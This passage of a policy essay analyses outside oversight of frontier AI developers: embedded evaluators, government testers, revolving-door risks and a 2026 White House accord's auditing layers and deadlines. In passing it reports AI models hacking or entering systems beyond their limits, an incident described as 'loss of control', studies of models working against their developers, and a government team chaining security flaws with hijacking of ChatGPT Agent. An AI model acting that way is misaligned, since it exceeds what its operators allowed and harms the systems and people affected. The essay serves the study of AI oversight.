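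OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access", but the assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff might discuss a shortened test. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen them over time. Both companies went further than any law required, but OpenAI has so far delivered less than Altman promised.

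thezvi makes a criticism that matters more for voluntary commitments. None of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and promises. METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run, Apollo will study whether models could work against their developers, and Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help with monitoring and debugging, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. All of this may make the models safer, but none of it would tell a government whether OpenAI had skipped a promised test.

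Money could compromise some evaluators. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm it named as an embedded evaluator, and that the two already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* says that Anthropic's evaluators must not hold its shares or receive funding from it. Accenture does not appear to meet that standard, unless the standard applies only to the evaluators with the most access.

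Even independent evaluators can have too much to read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic compares its plan to the inspectors who work permanently inside large banks, but Krell notes that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. The earlier inquiry into OpenAI's agents supports his view. Its three researchers had six days on site and, Mother Jones reports, had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

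### Government testers

Government institutes avoid the problem of auditors that depend on their clients for income. The main ones are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and Britain's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's experts found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The experts at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but then they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the AI agent itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

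OpenAI chose to publish this example, so we can learn little from it about how such testing goes when a company dislikes the result. But it shows that government employees can find flaws that a leading developer missed. The work required specialists in both computer security and AI agents. A general inspector with a checklist would probably have stopped at the other protections.

These institutes test models under voluntary agreements, so a company can limit or withdraw their access. A law could give them the right to test models and to demand internal records. Courts can already force companies to produce documents, but usually only after something has gone wrong. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of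 control". OpenAI can contest that number in court, but a regulator with access to the company's incident records could have checked it months earlier.

### Hiring between companies and government

A government that wants skilled testers will have to hire people from AI companies, and the companies will hire some of them back. These moves can make a regulator more competent, but an official who hopes to work for a company may be lenient with it.

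Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) looked for both effects in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*. They followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. Lawyers who later joined private firms that defend clients against the commission had generally pursued tougher cases, perhaps because a tough record was the best way to show their skill. The researchers also found some signs of leniency.

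In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners, by contrast, granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. This difference may exist because a court case shows a lawyer's skill to every potential employer, whereas few people apart from the applicant notice when an examiner is generous. If so, publishing evaluators' work under their names would make a reputation for toughness more valuable to them.

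The job changes among people who worked on the Carnegie report show how small the field is. Singer and colleagues disclose that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar (now at Anthropic), Dean Ball (now at OpenAI) and Michael Chen (now at California's Office of Emergency Services) finished their work on it before changing jobs. Another writer, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce, which OpenAI has since chosen as an assessor. California gained an employee who had studied its law closely, and two companies that the law covers gained people who know how officials might apply it. None of this shows that the report favours the companies.

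The study of German banks suggests that closeness between supervisors and companies can be a risk even when nobody changes jobs. In a later review, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) report that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits how far banks can exploit their models. An evaluator who shares an office with a developer's staff for a year learns more than a visitor would, but may also come to share their assumptions. Replacing some of the evaluators each year would reduce this risk, and those who stay could explain the systems to the newcomers.

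A ban on hiring from AI companies would leave a regulator unable to judge their work. It makes more sense to hire former employees, require them to sell their shares, and keep them off their old company's cases for a year or two. Officials who leave should also have to wait before joining a company they have assessed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, but a regulator should set its own rather than rely on those of the company it is assessing. The waiting period should not be too long, because a specialist who expects to be unemployable for five years after leaving government may never join it. The regulator could also pay officials for part of the waiting period, which would cost far less than losing them.

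## The White House accord of September 2026 as a worked case

Anthropic and OpenAI each set the terms on which their outside evaluators work. On 29 September 2026 those two companies and four others signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which every signatory should have an outside auditor. The accord also covers internal controls, a team to check them and a board committee.

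The signers were President Trump, Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). "Super Intelligence" is only the administration's new name for AI. Trump ordered the name change the same day, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

### The four layers

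Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the accord at length. Each company should

1. run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, especially around cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways,
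2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems,
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work,
4. give an independent committee of the board the job of overseeing all this, with reports from the internal team and the auditor.

Banks, manufacturers and health-care companies use much the same arrangement, as the National Law Review points out. It works best when each layer can catch what the previous one missed. Suppose the controls fail to stop 10% of a model's dangerous actions, the internal team notices half of those failures, and the auditor notices half of the rest. The share that nobody notices is

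10% × 50% × 50% = 2.5%

If the auditor sees only the internal team's records, it will find nothing the team missed, and the share will stay at 5% even though the company formally has four layers.

### Wording and omissions

The signers wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. The former official who criticised this wording in Homeland Security News Wire adds that "will" appears only near the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly and set standards. On a strict reading, a company could keep the firmest promise in the document just by attending the meetings. The closing statement that the companies are committed to the steps makes that reading hard to defend in public, but the statement sets no date.

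The same official used to negotiate security agreements with companies. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's layers could be effective, but they are hard to verify because no company has to publish its audit or show it to the government. Nobody can enforce them directly, since the accord has no penalties and puts no agency in charge.

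The National Law Review also points out that the accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and does not specify what the board committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem.

It is also unclear how the accord applies to some companies. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so it may have few frontier models to control. Musk signed for xAI, but the White House later listed SpaceX as the participant, so the fourth layer could refer to either company's board. Amazon and Microsoft signed the 2023 commitments but not this one. The Cato Institute asks what would happen if a new developer ignored the accord because it had never signed.

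### The December milestones

On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the White House statement.

| Promise | Deadline | What an outsider could check that day |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team. | 31 December 2026 | Only what the company discloses |
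| Hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety". | 31 December 2026 | The auditor's name, if someone announces it |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place. | 31 December 2026 | Whether the announcement exists and how specific it is |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls. | 31 January 2027 | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| "Aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance. | 31 January 2027 | Nothing that would prove a breach |

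These promises are easier to score than the accord itself because most of them have a date and a definite action. The board review is the exception, because a company that aimed to hold the meeting and failed has still kept its word. A scorer should therefore enter "cannot be scored" and record separately whether the committee met.

The companies must also hire auditors a month before they must have standards, so an auditor may have no agreed standards to audit against until the end of January. A board committee that met on 31 January could be reviewing compliance with standards the company had adopted the same day, so the first useful audit report will probably come later.

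The auditor's job may have changed too. In September it was to assess whether a company's controls work as intended. The phrase "to monitor model safety" could also mean testing the models, which requires different skills. The contract between the company and its auditor will determine whether the job includes testing, so it is worth asking what the contract covers.

### The procedure applied to each layer

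The table below restates each layer as a promise that someone could break. The wording in the first row is stricter than anything the companies have signed.

| | Internal controls | Internal team | External auditor | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable promise | By 31 January the company publishes which behaviours it monitors and which result would stop a release. It reports every case in which a model enters a system without permission. | By 31 December the company names a team leader who can hold a release and does not report to the product managers. | By 31 December the company names an auditor that has no other business with it. The government gets the auditor's full report by a fixed date. | By 31 January independent directors meet the auditor without executives present and record their decisions. |
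| Evidence that the company kept it | Incident logs that match reports from testers and victims | Dated records of releases that the team delayed or changed | The auditor's own account of its access, and repeat checks by a second team | Minutes, and later tests showing that each problem is gone |
| Likely reason for failure | Inability, because developers cannot yet reliably keep agents within their limits | Unwillingness to wait when a rival is about to release | Unwillingness to admit a strict auditor, or a shortage of good ones | Reluctance to overrule the chief executive, or a poor understanding of the report |
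| Best-suited measure | Direct rule: a required process and a duty to report incidents | Compliance-culture programme: authority over releases, bonuses that do not punish delay, and protected reporting | Direct rule on independence and access. Until one exists, federal contracts only for audited companies | Direct rule: directors certify in writing that the company has fixed the problems |
| Next step if it fails | A regulator restricts the model's access to outside systems until the control works. | The law requires a named officer with power to stop a release. | The task force names the companies without an auditor, and later a public body appoints one. | An inspector obtains the minutes and interviews the directors. |

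Several of the measures in the last two rows need a new law. The task force could name companies without one, and purchasing offices could probably favour audited companies under existing rules.

#### Internal controls

The first layer includes the accord's clearest test, which is that models should not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had both done so within the previous six months. If a scorer counted every new incident as a broken promise, both companies would probably fail quickly, and a company that detected few incidents would look better than one that searched carefully for them.

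A fairer score would depend on how soon the company noticed an incident, whether it told the people affected, and whether the same thing happened again. The number of incidents should be reported alongside the score. A penalty makes sense for hiding an incident or leaving a known fault unfixed. If the company lacks a working safeguard, restricting what the model can access protects the public better than a fine.

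#### The internal team

A company could meet the deadline just by renaming an existing team. Most signatories already had safety staff, so the date on which a team was formed is weak evidence, and an example of the team changing a release would be more informative.

A direct rule would be hard to enforce here, because an inspector cannot readily tell whether a team has real authority. That depends largely on bonuses and promotions, which the company controls. If the company's leaders do not want the team to win arguments, someone outside the company has to take the next step.

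#### The external auditor

If all six companies hire auditors on time, the accord will deserve only part of the credit, although the White House will be able to announce complete success. Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to outside evaluators about two weeks before the signing, so at most four of the six hires would be clearly new.

The work itself may still be new, even at those two companies. An audit of OpenAI's controls would come closer to checking whether the company follows its own safety practices than any of the outside assessments it announced in the autumn. A scorer should therefore compare the auditor's contract with earlier arrangements. If a company gives an existing evaluator a new title but the same work, it meets the milestone with no additional compliance.

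#### The board committee

The committee matters most when an auditor recommends delaying a valuable model. Directors who know little about AI may accept the executives' explanation, and those who understand the problem may still hesitate to overrule the chief executive. Written certification would make it harder for directors to claim later that nobody had told them about the problem.

A director who might be sued over the certificate would have a reason to ask for a narrower audit, so the rule would have to fix the scope of the audit first.

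### How much pressure stands behind the accord

The earlier example of a background threat suggests roughly what the companies might do. A 10% chance of a law that would cost $400 million made voluntary action worth up to $40 million. An auditor, an internal team and a few board meetings might cost $30 million, so a calculating company would pay for them. But it would not accept a $100 million delay if the auditor found a problem. On these figures, a weak threat would get a company to meet every December milestone but not to act on a bad audit.

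A 10% chance may even be generous, given what happened in Congress during 2026.

- June: Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.
- 11 September: Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the Senate negotiations the likeliest route to action that year, but reported disagreement over how far a bill should go.
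- 16 September: Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to speed up a bill that would require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced models. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that it might reach as far as software for analysing prescriptions, News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported.
- 29 September: On the day of the signing, the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.
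- The same week: A Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Democrat. He promised to keep pushing it, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

Kennedy had tried the fast route of unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so his defeat is weak evidence of how a majority would vote. None of the bills had become law by late November. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors would then have to start again between the accord's two deadlines.

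The president is a further obstacle because he can veto a bill. In the weeks before the signing, he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and called people who raised safety concerns "Traitors", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Crusade With Embarrassing Mistake*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up his terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company would have had little reason to think that breaking the accord would make him support a law.

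Federal legislation is an odd threat because some of the companies want it. In June, OpenAI published its own proposal, which included what it called "reverse federalism", under which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. The failure of a federal bill would not reward good conduct by a company that prefers one national law to several state laws.

State laws put more pressure on the companies than Congress does. California already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadlines. Any improvement that winter could therefore come from New York's law rather than the accord. To separate their effects, a researcher would need companies' internal plans from before December, or a change at a company that the state laws do not cover.

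These laws also give the companies a simple way to show that they mean what they signed. A developer could copy the four layers, with dates and named officers, into the framework it publishes under California law. The state attorney general could then penalise the developer for departing from them, at least on matters of catastrophic risk. A company that refuses may have good reasons, but it should have to explain them.

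Companies also face pressure from the courts and the government. On the day of the signing, a Californian legal non-profit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Nautilus's *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The Commerce Department's suspension of Fable 5 showed that the government can act without a safety statute. The Cato Institute complains that the accord sets no limits on that power, since companies cannot tell whether a good audit would protect them from legal action or a market ban.

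### The defence

The Cato Institute makes the most developed case for the accord. It argues that companies can change their controls as models change and choose their own auditors, so they avoid the delays of a government licensing system. An audit can find a weak process before anyone gets hurt, and if something goes wrong, a court can use the audits to tell recklessness from an honest accident. The institute also argues that the Federal Trade Commission can enforce a public promise.

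The argument for flexibility is sound for the first layer, where a prescribed control could be obsolete within months. It is weaker for the third layer, because the freedom to choose an auditor led to false readings in Gujarat, and a rule on who pays the auditor would not become outdated when models change.

An FTC deception case would depend on the wording of the commitments, and "we believe each company should" is a poor basis for one. The December milestones are a better basis, but the White House announced them, and the case would be stronger if the companies repeated them to customers in their own names. The FTC would also have to act against companies whose self-policing the president has endorsed.

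Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted by The Western Journal. He signed it, so his praise is not independent. The National Law Review is more cautious, saying the accord may matter most as a draft for legislation. Congress could later require the same four layers and add standards for auditors. This defence of the accord would hold even if the companies did little in the meantime, although if the accord failed, legislators might conclude that its design was wrong.

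### The criticism

Critics most often object that nothing happens to a company that breaks the accord. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted by Nautilus, calls it "deeply unimpressive" because companies may define safety for themselves and face no stated consequences. Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, adds that the signers left "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined and proposed no way to measure them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) accepts self-regulation as a starting point but argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight.

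The accord also names no enforcer. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force that met the companies in December may be the same body. Officials who can call all six companies to a meeting have some influence, but the accord gives them no penalty to impose on a company that stops attending.

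Others object that the accord asks for little new. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that state and federal drafts already include internal controls and outside auditors. The companies' own safety frameworks also overlap with the first layer. This criticism is fair for the internal team and many of the controls, but less fair for an auditor that checks whether a company does what it has written down, because few outsiders had been able to check that at any of the six companies.

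The psychologist Gary Marcus, a regular critic of the AI industry, noticed that the accord included no slowdown and no legal duty. In mid-September Amodei had called for slower development of new models until safeguards caught up, and for a law requiring outside audits. Altman and Musk publicly agreed with him, and two weeks later all three men's companies signed the accord. It apparently records what all the signers could accept, including a president who opposed both proposals, so it is a poor measure of what the more cautious companies would be willing to do.

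### What would count by February 2027

Both sides will be able to claim success in February unless they agree in advance on what would count.

| Outcome by the end of February 2027 | Which side it supports |
|---|---|
| A company delays or changes a release after its auditor or internal team objected, and dated records show it. | The defence, strongly |
| All six name an auditor, and the auditors confirm that they can report to the government without the company's approval. | The defence |
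| A company writes the four layers into a framework that state law makes binding. | The defence, including the view of the accord as a draft law |
| A company misses a deadline, and officials publicly name it and get a new date. | The defence, because someone is enforcing the promise |
| A company misses a deadline and nobody in government reacts. | The critics, strongly |
| The announced controls repeat the company's earlier safety framework. | The critics who see little new |
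| The auditors stay anonymous, or the public hears only that a company passed. | The critics |
| Every announcement arrives on time, and no serious incident follows. | Neither |

The signatories are most likely to advertise the last outcome. Even an indifferent company can easily make announcements, and a few months without an incident prove little.

If the FTC has brought no case by February, that should not count against the defence, since the agency took years to penalise Facebook. Officials can request a missing auditor's name in an afternoon, so their silence about a missed deadline would be much better evidence that nobody intends to enforce the accord.

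The results will probably differ between companies. If Anthropic and OpenAI meet every milestone and two others miss most of them, an average would hide the main finding, that the accord did not change the companies that had promised least before. A scorer should publish a separate record for each of the six companies, starting with what that company was already doing on 28 September.
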